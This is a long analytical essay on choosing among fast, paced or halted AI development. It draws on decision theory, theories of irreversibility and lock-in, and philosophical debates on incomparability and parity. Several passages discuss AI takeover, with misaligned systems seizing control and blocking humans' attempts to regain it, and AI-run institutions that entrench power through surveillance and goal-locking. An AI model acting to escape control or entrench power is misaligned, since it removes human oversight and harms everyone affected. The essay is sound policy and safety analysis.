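# Choosing between irreversible AI development paths when their long-run outcomes cannot be fully ranked

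## The decision and the terms it needs

An AI development path is defined by how fast AI is developed over a number of years, which safeguards accompany it and who controls the result. In late 2026, governments and AI companies are choosing among such paths, and the main question is whether to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, and how fast. Some people want to develop it as fast as possible, others want to pace its development, and others want to halt. Decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and values should choose, has a standard method for choices under risk, which needs a probability for each way the world might be and a score for each outcome. People who have thought hard about superintelligence disagree about both the probabilities and the scores, and several of the outcomes they describe would be permanent.

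### The choice in late 2026

In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the proof threw mathematics into disarray. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI systems have become better at building the next generation of AI systems. If he is right, developers have less and less time to find out what went wrong with one generation before the next arrives.

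Powerful figures in business and government favor developing AI quickly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a business conference in September to "run as fast as you can" and said that no new laws were necessary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same month, citing competition and saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

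Pacing means deliberately moderating when developers build AI systems above a given capability. In an open letter in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for the tools to do this, and some of their employers have since moved toward the same position. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote on November 30 that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On the same day, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

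Those who want a halt would stop development earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running. The two lawmakers published the bill on September 23, and it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think building superintelligence in the near future would almost certainly end in doom, appear to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, though they want a ban of unlimited duration.

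None of these paths is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. He adds that other technologies would keep creating dangers in a world without superintelligence. He describes the decision as one between different risky trajectories, which seems right. Showing that one path is dangerous therefore doesn't settle the decision, because every alternative has dangers too.

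### Expected value and rankings

The usual way to compare risky options is by expected value, which means multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom's simplest model is an example. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it arrived and went well, because medicine could then hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose also that launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone at once. The expected remaining life after a launch is then 1,400 × (1 − x) years. This is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%, so by this measure launching is better than never launching, even at a very high risk of extinction.

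The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on what the score measures. Bostrom counts the years lived by people who already exist, a standpoint philosophers call person-affecting. He says he is leaving the impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live later, for another occasion. In 2003, he showed that on the impersonal standpoint even very long delays can be justified if they lower the risk of extinction. A thoughtful person could accept either standpoint.

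A valuation is one reasonable way of scoring outcomes. A decision maker, whether one person or a parliament, may hold several valuations and be unable to choose among them.

With one valuation and one set of probabilities, every option gets a single number, so the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. With several valuations, the ranking may have gaps. Suppose we rank countries by how well their inhabitants live, looking only at income and life expectancy. A country that is both richer and longer-lived than its neighbour ranks above it. If it is richer but shorter-lived, we can't rank the two without deciding how much income a year of life is worth, and reasonable people may give a range of answers. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs but not others. Two options are unranked when neither is better and they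 are not equally good. Some philosophers hold that such options are incomparable, while others hold that they stand in a further relation called parity.

A partial ordering can still rule out some options. If one option scores higher than another on every accepted valuation, whatever the accepted probabilities, the decision maker can drop the worse option without settling the disagreements. For example, if two paths have the same speed and cost, but developers on one leave their models easier to steal, hardly anyone would need a theory of value to reject that path. The choice is hard when each option is better on some accepted view.

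### No way back, no agreed probabilities, no full ranking

A choice is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would take more than anyone would or could give. Most regulation of dangerous technology assumes that mistakes can be corrected. For example, engineers investigate a crash and change the design, and the next aircraft is safer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that regulators of advanced AI must assess risk in advance, because after-the-fact evaluation does not work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) similarly urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. But delaying or banning development can also have irreversible effects. People who die during a delay cannot be brought back, and later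 generations might be unable to lift a ban. A society might also fix its rulers or values permanently, a state known as lock-in, without any catastrophe.

The probabilities are even harder to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of disaster near certainty. The AI Futures Project works through an example in which a full-speed transition has a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and a regulated one about 40%, but its members stress that they are highly uncertain how difficult alignment is, meaning the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The evidence does not settle this disagreement, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when decision makers cannot settle on one probability distribution,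 or even on a full list of what might happen. An insurer who covers house fires knows roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones, but nobody has a comparable figure for the failure of alignment.

Amodei also objects that talk of *the* probability of disaster is misleading, because it treats AI as a roll of the dice when the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, so when setting up the problem it helps to separate what nobody chooses, such as how difficult alignment turns out to be, from what people do choose, such as how much time they give themselves to work on it. There is still deep uncertainty about what nobody chooses, while the effect of good or bad choices appears in how well each path turns out.

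The last difficulty concerns value, and it would remain even if the probabilities were known. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether to accelerate AI to cure disease and reach abundance sooner, or to slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He observes that people in every generation have been confident about the perfect society and wrong in ways their descendants found obvious, and warns that decisions made during this transition could set the course of the future indefinitely. Suppose one future has cures within a decade but leaves power with a few people, while another has cures a generation later but gives the public more say in what happens next. Neither is clearly better, and it seems no more plausible that they are exactly equal. MacAskill infers that society should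 aim for a position from which it can still reach a very good future, which may be wise advice but does not rank these two futures.

Standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to appraise projects and regulations, can account for irreversibility, because an analyst can treat a loss as permanent and calculate the value of waiting. It does not accommodate the other two difficulties. To compute a net benefit, the analyst has to express every effect in one unit, usually money, and weight it by one set of probabilities. Each option then has a single number, and numbers can always be ranked, so the complete ranking is not evidence that the options themselves can be fully ranked.

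When people disagree about probabilities or valuations, analysts commonly rerun the calculation with different inputs. If the same option comes out best every time, the disagreement does not affect the choice. If the best option changes, the analysts have learned something about what the decision depends on, but they still have to decide. They might instead average over all the probabilities and valuations, but that requires weights, and people who could not agree on a probability or a valuation have no obvious reason to agree on the weights.

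### An example with three paths

An invented example shows how this happens. A government must choose once among three paths (fast, paced or halt). The world is in one of two states. In the first, alignment is tractable, so even hurried developers will probably achieve it. In the second, alignment is hard, and hurried developers will fail. The government's advisers cannot agree on how likely the second state is. They accept any probability from 0.1 to 0.6 and see no grounds for picking one.

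They also accept two valuations, the second of which counts permanent loss more heavily than the first. The numbers illustrate the structure of the problem and are not estimates of anything about real AI.

| Path | First valuation: tractable | First valuation: hard | Second valuation: tractable | Second valuation: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Paced | 70 | 40 | 80 | −20 |
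| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The fast path brings the largest benefits if alignment is tractable and the worst outcome if it is hard. On the paced path, the benefits come later, but developers have more time to notice trouble, so there is less damage if alignment is hard. The halt path scores 30 in both states because nobody builds a superintelligence, so the difficulty of aligning one makes no difference. Under the second valuation, the fast path's score in the hard state falls to −100 because the loss is permanent. The paced path's score also falls in that state, because pacing reduces the danger without removing it. In the tractable state, the paced path's score rises from 70 to 80 because the delay in benefits is only a temporary loss, which now counts for less.

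If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the fast path has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p, or 100 − 100p, on the first valuation, and the paced path has 70 − 30p. On the second valuation, the fast path has 100 − 200p and the paced path has 80 − 100p. The halt path is worth 30 on both valuations, whatever the value of p. The expected values at three probabilities within the accepted range are as follows.

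| Valuation and path | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation, fast | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| First valuation, paced | 67 | 61 | 52 |
| First valuation, halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second valuation, fast | 80 | 40 | −20 |
| Second valuation, paced | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Second valuation, halt | 30 | 30 | 30 |

On the first valuation, the fast path ranks highest when p is below 3/7 (about 0.43), and the paced path ranks highest when p is above it. Halting never ranks highest because the paced path scores higher in both states. On the second valuation, the fast path ranks highest when p is below 0.2, the paced path when p is between 0.2 and 0.5, and halting when p is above 0.5.

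Settling only one of the two disagreements would not be enough to choose a path. If the advisers all adopted the second valuation, the choice would still depend on p, because each of the three paths is best for some values of p between 0.1 and 0.6. If they all agreed instead that p is 0.3, the fast path would be best by 70 to 61 under the first valuation, and the paced path would be best by 50 to 40 under the second.

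## What makes an AI development path irreversible

In the example of the three paths, fast development scored −100 in the hard state under the second valuation because the loss would be permanent. To use such a valuation, the government's advisers need to know which losses count as permanent. Environmental scientists often call changes irreversible without defining the term. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 articles that relied on the idea, and about three quarters gave no definition.

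### Three senses of the word

In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if nobody can ever return to the earlier state. The extinction of a species is the usual example. Buhr and colleagues call this categorical irreversibility and contrast it with relative irreversibility, which depends on the timescale people care about. The loss of an ice sheet that would take ten thousand years to regrow is irreversible only in the relative sense, because no government can plan on the ice sheet's return.

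A change may also be irreversible because undoing it costs too much. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that this is a matter of degree, since people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. Economists call sunk costs irreversible, such as the money a firm spends on advertising and cannot get back. Sometimes the obstacle is psychological. Sunstein cites the American judge Stephen Breyer, who suggested that officials have a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down a project once it is built.

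The third sense concerns compensation. People who mourn a species usually mean that it was unique and that no sum of money would replace it. Sunstein stresses that this does not make it infinitely valuable, because people give up only some things to protect what they cherish. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), he counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if the available remedies are not enough.

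A change can be irreversible in one sense and not in another. If a company deletes the only copy of an AI model, nobody can recover that exact model, but a newly trained one may serve just as well. A country can regain its democracy after forty years of dictatorship, but nothing makes up for the lives its people did not get to lead.

### Measuring how many futures an act closes off

Every act is irreversible in one sense, as Sunstein acknowledges, because time runs in only one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. But fast, paced and halted development would all be irreversible in this sense, so this sense cannot help anyone choose among them. Permanence alone is not a reason for caution either. Sunstein remarks that a lost wisdom tooth never grows back, yet nobody takes special precautions for wisdom teeth. A useful definition has to ignore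 details such as which July the couple spent in Greece, and keep the features that matter under some accepted valuation, such as whether humans survive and who holds power.

A definition of irreversibility also has to allow for degrees. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a 2018 paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, addresses this problem in the design of software agents that avoid needless damage. It writes R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which in the simplest version is the probability that an agent starting in x would ever get to y if it followed the best possible plan. One could penalise the agent by 1 − R, where R is the reachability of the state it ought to have preserved. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so once an agent has broken one of a hundred vases, the penalty gives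 it no reason to spare the rest.

Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the current state c with a baseline state b:

d(c; b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The formula measures how much harder each of the n possible states s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages these losses. In one test, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It cannot exactly undo the push in either direction, but pushing the box into a corner leaves it stuck there, which makes many more states unreachable. The simple penalty is the same for both pushes, while relative reachability gives the less damaging one a smaller penalty.

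A society's development path is more irreversible the more it lowers the chances of reaching futures that were open before. Suppose that five kinds of future matter, and that each has a 0.5 chance of coming about if its supporters do their best. (These chances need not add up to one, because each assumes a different effort.) One act makes a single future impossible and leaves the other four chances unchanged, so the average loss is 0.1. Another act cuts all five chances to 0.1, so the average loss is 0.4. Under a yes-or-no test, where an act is irreversible only if it makes some future impossible, only the first act would count, although the second causes four times the average loss.

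Before applying this to AI, we must say whose efforts count, because a society is not a single agent. A dictator could always resign, and if we count that as an available plan, dictatorship closes off no options. It seems better to treat the resistance of those in power as a fixed obstacle and ask what everyone else could still achieve.

The formula weights every state equally, but people disagree about which futures are worth keeping open, so any choice of weights is a value judgment. If one path leaves every worthwhile future at least as reachable as another path does, and some more reachable, it is less irreversible under any weighting. If each path closes off a future that the other keeps open, the two may be unranked even in how irreversible they are.

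The baseline against which change is measured also matters. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would take sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. They prefer to compare the agent's act with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that moment. In AI policy, doing nothing could mean that the government leaves developers alone or that developers build nothing. Whichever path one treats as the default will look harmless, so it is fairer to compare the paths directly with one another.

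### Lock-in and path dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. This definition can include cases in which rulers could change course but never want to. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that these are some of the most important cases, and that the term "lock-in" leaves them out because it suggests a state that nobody can leave.

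MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. For example, which country leads the world after superintelligence arrives might matter for a very long time, even if that country's government later changes a great deal.

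MacAskill argues that history could settle into a permanent state despite its past instability, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles in a slot. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Past rulers died, could not fix their successors' values, and were vulnerable to new technologies and foreign armies. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these limits. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That number is a personal judgement, but the reasons earlier regimes fell are specific enough that we can ask whether each would still apply.

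### Extinction, published weights, power and space

Human extinction would be permanent, but MacAskill notes that another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he sees roughly an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. On these guesses, there is about a one in four chance that nobody replaces us. Human extinction is therefore a smaller loss to someone who values civilisation of any kind than to someone who values human civilisation in particular.

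If humans lost control to AI, the AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who calls this a disaster for the very long run must therefore judge that civilisation worse than one that humans control. People alive at the time could object without making that comparison. They might also find it very hard to regain control, since the systems could foresee and prevent any attempt.

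Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The weights are the numbers a developer obtains by training the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The developer also can't stop people from removing the safeguards.

Concentrated power could last because those who hold it can use it to get more. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but severe case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The Forethought essay adds that if AI capabilities grow faster and faster, even a small lead could become decisive. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. If so, the point of no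 return could come long before anyone has the technology to rule forever.

Space settlement might make an early distribution of power permanent. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, and allocating them first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms because it depends on a military balance that nobody can yet observe.

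### AI-enforced institutions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that an institution could last for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that AGI would make such an institution feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

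An institution must first preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave much to interpretation, but a digital mind could store a detailed understanding of what the founders wanted and apply it to new cases. To guard against copying errors, the institution would keep several copies and use the version most of them agree on. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

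A dominant institution also needs staff who pursue its goals. Human officials and soldiers have desires of their own, and many regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to obey. AGI systems could replace these people if somebody solved the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the systems would only need to be human-level and the institution could ban more efficient rivals, which would let it use slow and expensive checks.

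The systems must also keep the same goals as they learn. When a hard case arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also reset its working systems often and have other systems supervise them. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could forbid it, even if that halted philosophy or technology.

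Finally, the institution has to survive natural disasters and human opposition. Most natural disasters are local, and nuclear-powered machines would keep running even if an asteroid darkened the sky for years. The institution could assign an AI to watch every person, if it thought this necessary. All this assumes it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. If so, the three authors are fairly confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

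In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) rejects the link between immortality and stable values. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change, and that old software decays. Some evidence supports him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Resetting the AI systems would answer part of Hanson's objection, because firms cannot restore their founders' minds. But an institution that protects its goals by refusing to learn would be vulnerable to any rival that kept learning, so the argument for stable values depends heavily on the institution being dominant.

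Hanson doubts that any single power will achieve it, and can easily imagine a world of competing immortals. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-in*, agrees that military competition is the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology. But he thinks that competition might have a predictable result, with the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings taking over most of the galaxy. Hanson adds that aliens would challenge any ruler of Earth in about a billion years, which is too distant to matter much for a decision in 2026.

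Alignment is another weak point. If it proves too hard, nobody can build a loyal AI institution, but according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, rule by misaligned AI is then more likely than a return to ordinary politics. That outcome would also be irreversible.

It is also unclear whether anyone would want such an institution. Karnofsky notes that an open society can choose lock-in at any time but may never get the chance to reopen afterward. If the chance of entering a permanent regime stayed at 0.1% a year, a society would have about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years and almost no chance for ten thousand. Safeguards could lower the yearly chance, but they would have to last too.

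The claim about millions of years is stronger than a government needs when it chooses among the three paths. A regime that lasted two centuries would prevent most of what people alive today and their grandchildren could hope for. Loyal AI soldiers and cheap surveillance would make such a regime possible even if Hanson is right about the very long run.

### Restraint can be irreversible too

Caution can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein gives the example of a five-year delay to an oil project, which means people can never have the oil at the time they would have used it. He also notes that efforts to limit climate change may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. Economists assign extra value to reversible choices, but this does not settle which option to choose when both have irreversible effects.

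Delaying superintelligence causes at least three such losses. The most obvious is that people die during the delay, about 124 million every two years at the daily rate Bostrom cites. For those a superintelligence could have saved, the loss is irreversible in all three senses.

A country or company that slows down may also lose its lead, which is one reason Amodei opposes a pause. If small leads become decisive, the loss of a few months could be permanent. But a developer that keeps its lead might then be impossible to dislodge, so the argument is as much about who should be ahead as about speed.

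The third problem is enforcement. A permanent ban needs a body that can detect and stop forbidden projects everywhere, for as long as the ban lasts. Hanson fears that central powers strong enough to limit competition would also freeze society's values, and he criticises MacAskill for overlooking this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AI-based institution could preserve. Some people might welcome the permanence, because a ban that the next government could easily lift would be of little use to someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. Sunstein compares such commitments to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast because he did not trust his later judgement.

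### A pause, a release and a ban

A two-year pause that ends automatically is irreversible for people who die because it delayed a cure. For society as a whole, it leaves nearly every future about as reachable as before, provided that rivals pause too. If they don't, the pause may rule out futures in which the more careful developer stays ahead. How heavily the deaths count against the pause depends on whether one takes the person-affecting or the impersonal standpoint.

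Any release of open weights counts as irreversible under the yes-or-no test, whether the model writes poems or designs pathogens. The graded definition separates these cases because it depends on which futures become harder to reach. It also depends on what would have happened without the release. If a competitor were going to publish an equally capable model six months later, the release would bring the danger forward by six months, although any catastrophe in those months would still be permanent. A release might also make other futures easier to reach, for instance by preventing one company from monopolising the technology, but relative reachability does not count such gains. Even so, publishing the weights permanently removes the option of withholding them, while a developer that waits can usually still publish later.

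How easily governments could reverse a global ban depends on who enforces it, though a ban looks like the most reversible of the three because governments can repeal a treaty. If states enforce it loosely, they can lift it easily, but it may also fail to stop anyone. A ban enforced by a world authority with its own police and AI systems may work for centuries and be nearly impossible to end. An expiry date would help, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. However, an authority with enough power could ignore the date.

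Fast development might end in extinction, which would close off every human future, including all those that a ban would allow. A strictly enforced ban would close off the futures in which superintelligence arrives soon and cures people alive today. So nobody can say which path is more irreversible without deciding how likely these losses are and how much each one matters.

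## Why some long-run outcomes may have no ranking

Two people could agree on how likely each of these losses is and still be unable to rank the resulting futures. This seemed to be the case when comparing early cures with power in a few hands to later cures with more public say. A philosophical argument supports this impression, but philosophers disagree about what explains the apparent lack of a ranking.

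### The small-improvement argument

In this argument, A is the future with early cures and B is the one with more public say. A+ is the same as A, except that its people also have a cure for hay fever.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A must also be better than anything equally good as A. If A and B were equally good, adding a cure for hay fever to A would make it better than B. It is hard to believe that such a small benefit could settle whether a few people should hold power.

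Ronald de Sousa used an argument of this kind in 1974 against the assumption that rational preferences are complete, and Joseph Raz later applied it to value. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, and then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. Saving the father therefore brings a small extra benefit. If the two rescues were equally good, the counselling would break the tie, but for many people it would not settle the choice.

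No single score can represent this pattern. If neither A's score nor B's were higher, the two would be equal, and any increase in A's score would put A ahead.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premises 1 and 3 are easier to doubt, because someone who cannot tell which future is better might wrongly think they know that neither is better.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

We may be unable to rank two futures even when we know everything relevant about them, so the simplest explanation, that one is better and we don't know which, may not always hold. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) reconstructs an argument for this from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely by taste. Someone who has tried both knows everything relevant, yet may find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to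 the pie may not settle the matter. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The choice would apparently remain hard even with a perfect forecast of what he would achieve and how she would fare.

This reply is more convincing for desserts than for AI futures. People are the authority on what tastes good to them, but they could know every fact about two societies and still be mistaken about how much self-government is worth. Wang notes that a minority of philosophers think all such choices are hard only because we don't know how the options compare.

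John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter of a book that Andersson and Herlitz edited, he compares "better than" with "redder than". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple definitely is not, but some colours between pure red and bluish purple are borderline cases. We could make "redder than" precise in many ways, which Broome calls sharpenings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. We can treat the valuations in the example of the three paths as sharpenings of "better than", since one path is definitely better than another if it is better on every sharpening.

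Broome once argued that vagueness and incomparability cannot both occur in the same comparison. He relied on a "collapsing principle": if y is not more F than x, and it is not definitely false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indefinite whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze without the crown is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that it is. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to contain part of the crown but not all of it, which is false.

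Broome argues for vagueness on other grounds in his newer chapter. The small-improvement argument cannot refute him because, as Espinoza (2008) argued in *The small improvement argument*, it does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

Raz held that some options are incomparable, so reason leaves the choice between them open. This claim is stronger than saying they have no common unit. Goodman points out that nobody has a unit for both watching television and falling in love, but most people can easily say which they prefer. Chang argues against Raz that people facing a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which they could hardly do if the options were incomparable.

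Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation instead. Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She argues that such options are comparable with a "chaining argument". Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so those two are comparable. The painter could be improved in small steps, each in one respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

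The argument resembles the ancient puzzle that if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way. Henrik Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability*, also challenges the assumption about small differences. These objections are serious, and the case for parity over incomparability is weaker than the case that there is some gap to explain.

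Parity and incomparability mainly differ in what an agent can do next. Chang thinks people can create a reason for one option by committing to it. Under either view, a government has no ranking of A and B before it makes such a commitment.

### The case for a complete ranking

Dorr and colleagues deny that rankings have any gaps. They defend the principle that if two things can be assessed in some respect at all, one of them is at least as good in that respect as the other. They apply this to every comparative expression in ordinary language, from "better" to "funnier". Part of their evidence is that everyone infers from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. This inference would be invalid if the two papers could be incomparable.

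Their stronger argument uses a chain of careers. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist is unranked with a career in law, and remains so if the clarinettist earns ten dollars more a year. The law career then links the two versions of the clarinet career, because it is unranked with both. Another law career can link the better-paid version to one that pays ten dollars more, and so on, until a series of unranked pairs connects a poor career to an excellent one.

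But a good career is surely better than one that isn't good. So if two careers are unranked, either both are good or neither is. It follows that every career in the chain is good or none is, which is absurd. To avoid this, someone who believes in gaps would have to say that the chain breaks exactly where careers become good, again where they become very good, and at every other such boundary. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, because weighing salary against satisfaction is no easier at the boundary than anywhere else.

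They attribute the apparent gaps to vagueness. People who say that neither of two comedians was funnier, and that they weren't equally funny either, are speaking like people who say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. They mean only that none of these descriptions is definitely true. In the small-improvement argument, people may also begin with a coarse standard, on which A and B count as equal, and switch to a finer one when they hear about A+. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good without conceding that one more term of teaching would have decided the matter.

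Chang objects to the appeal to vagueness. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing important is left to ask. But if we stipulate that one career is better than another, the question of which to choose seems as open as before. Dorr and colleagues answer that people are just as reluctant to name the exact point in a long series of careers where the careers become good, which is plainly a matter of vagueness. Other philosophers reject the principle that a good thing is always better than one that isn't good. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggest that a relation that leaves some pairs unranked may be useful in theory, even if the English word "better" has no such gaps. Dorr and colleagues accept that such a relation could be interesting but insist that the original questions about what is better would remain.

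If Dorr and colleagues are right, one of the two futures is at least as good as the other, but nothing anyone could discover would settle which. Learning that they are right would therefore not help a government much, and the government could treat the two futures as unranked when choosing between them.

Another argument for completeness comes from choices under risk. In Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), a collector called Mira doesn't prefer to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she isn't indifferent to either trade. Someone offers her a coin toss, with the first trade on heads and the second on tails. Either way, she ends up with something she doesn't prefer to what she has now, so it seems she shouldn't prefer the toss.

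But suppose that Mira is neutral about risk and values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last. She should then be indifferent between keeping what she has and rolling a four-sided die on which she gains four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, gains four marbles, or loses four marbles. The roll improves if we add four marbles to the result where she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result where she loses marbles. She should prefer this improved roll to what she has. In two of its results, she gains four matchsticks and loses an average of two marbles. In the other two, she gains four marbles and loses an average of two matchsticks. The improved roll is therefore worth the same to her as the coin toss, so she should prefer the toss after all.

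If Mira had a fixed exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks, the conflict would disappear, because at any rate she would prefer at least one of the two trades. This is some evidence for completeness. The alternative is to give up one of the principles behind the puzzle, as Lederman does in developing a theory. Someone who compares options by expected value on every valuation they accept would take the toss, because on average it adds one marble and one matchstick. They must then accept that a gamble can be better than the status quo even when none of its possible results is.

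Incomplete preferences also expose an agent to money pumps, in which a series of individually acceptable trades leaves it worse off. But complete preferences would have to cover every possible outcome. Bales and colleagues point out that our actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and that no finite mind could hold consistent preferences over all of them. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2018), Blume, Easley and Halpern represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of probabilities and utilities, and note that a person may have several utilities because they have not had time to think.

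### Freedom, safety and other plural values

Suppose one AI path leaves people's computers unmonitored and carries a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic each century. Another path monitors every computer and cuts the chance to 1%. Many people would find neither path better, and would not change their minds if monitoring cut the chance to 0.99% instead.

Someone with several values can still rank some pairs of options. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Options are unranked only when the gains and losses are close enough that the answer depends on the exchange rate between the values. If a government thinks a unit of freedom is worth somewhere between one and three units of safety, it will give up one unit of freedom for four of safety but not for half a unit. If it is offered two units, it has no ranking between accepting and refusing.

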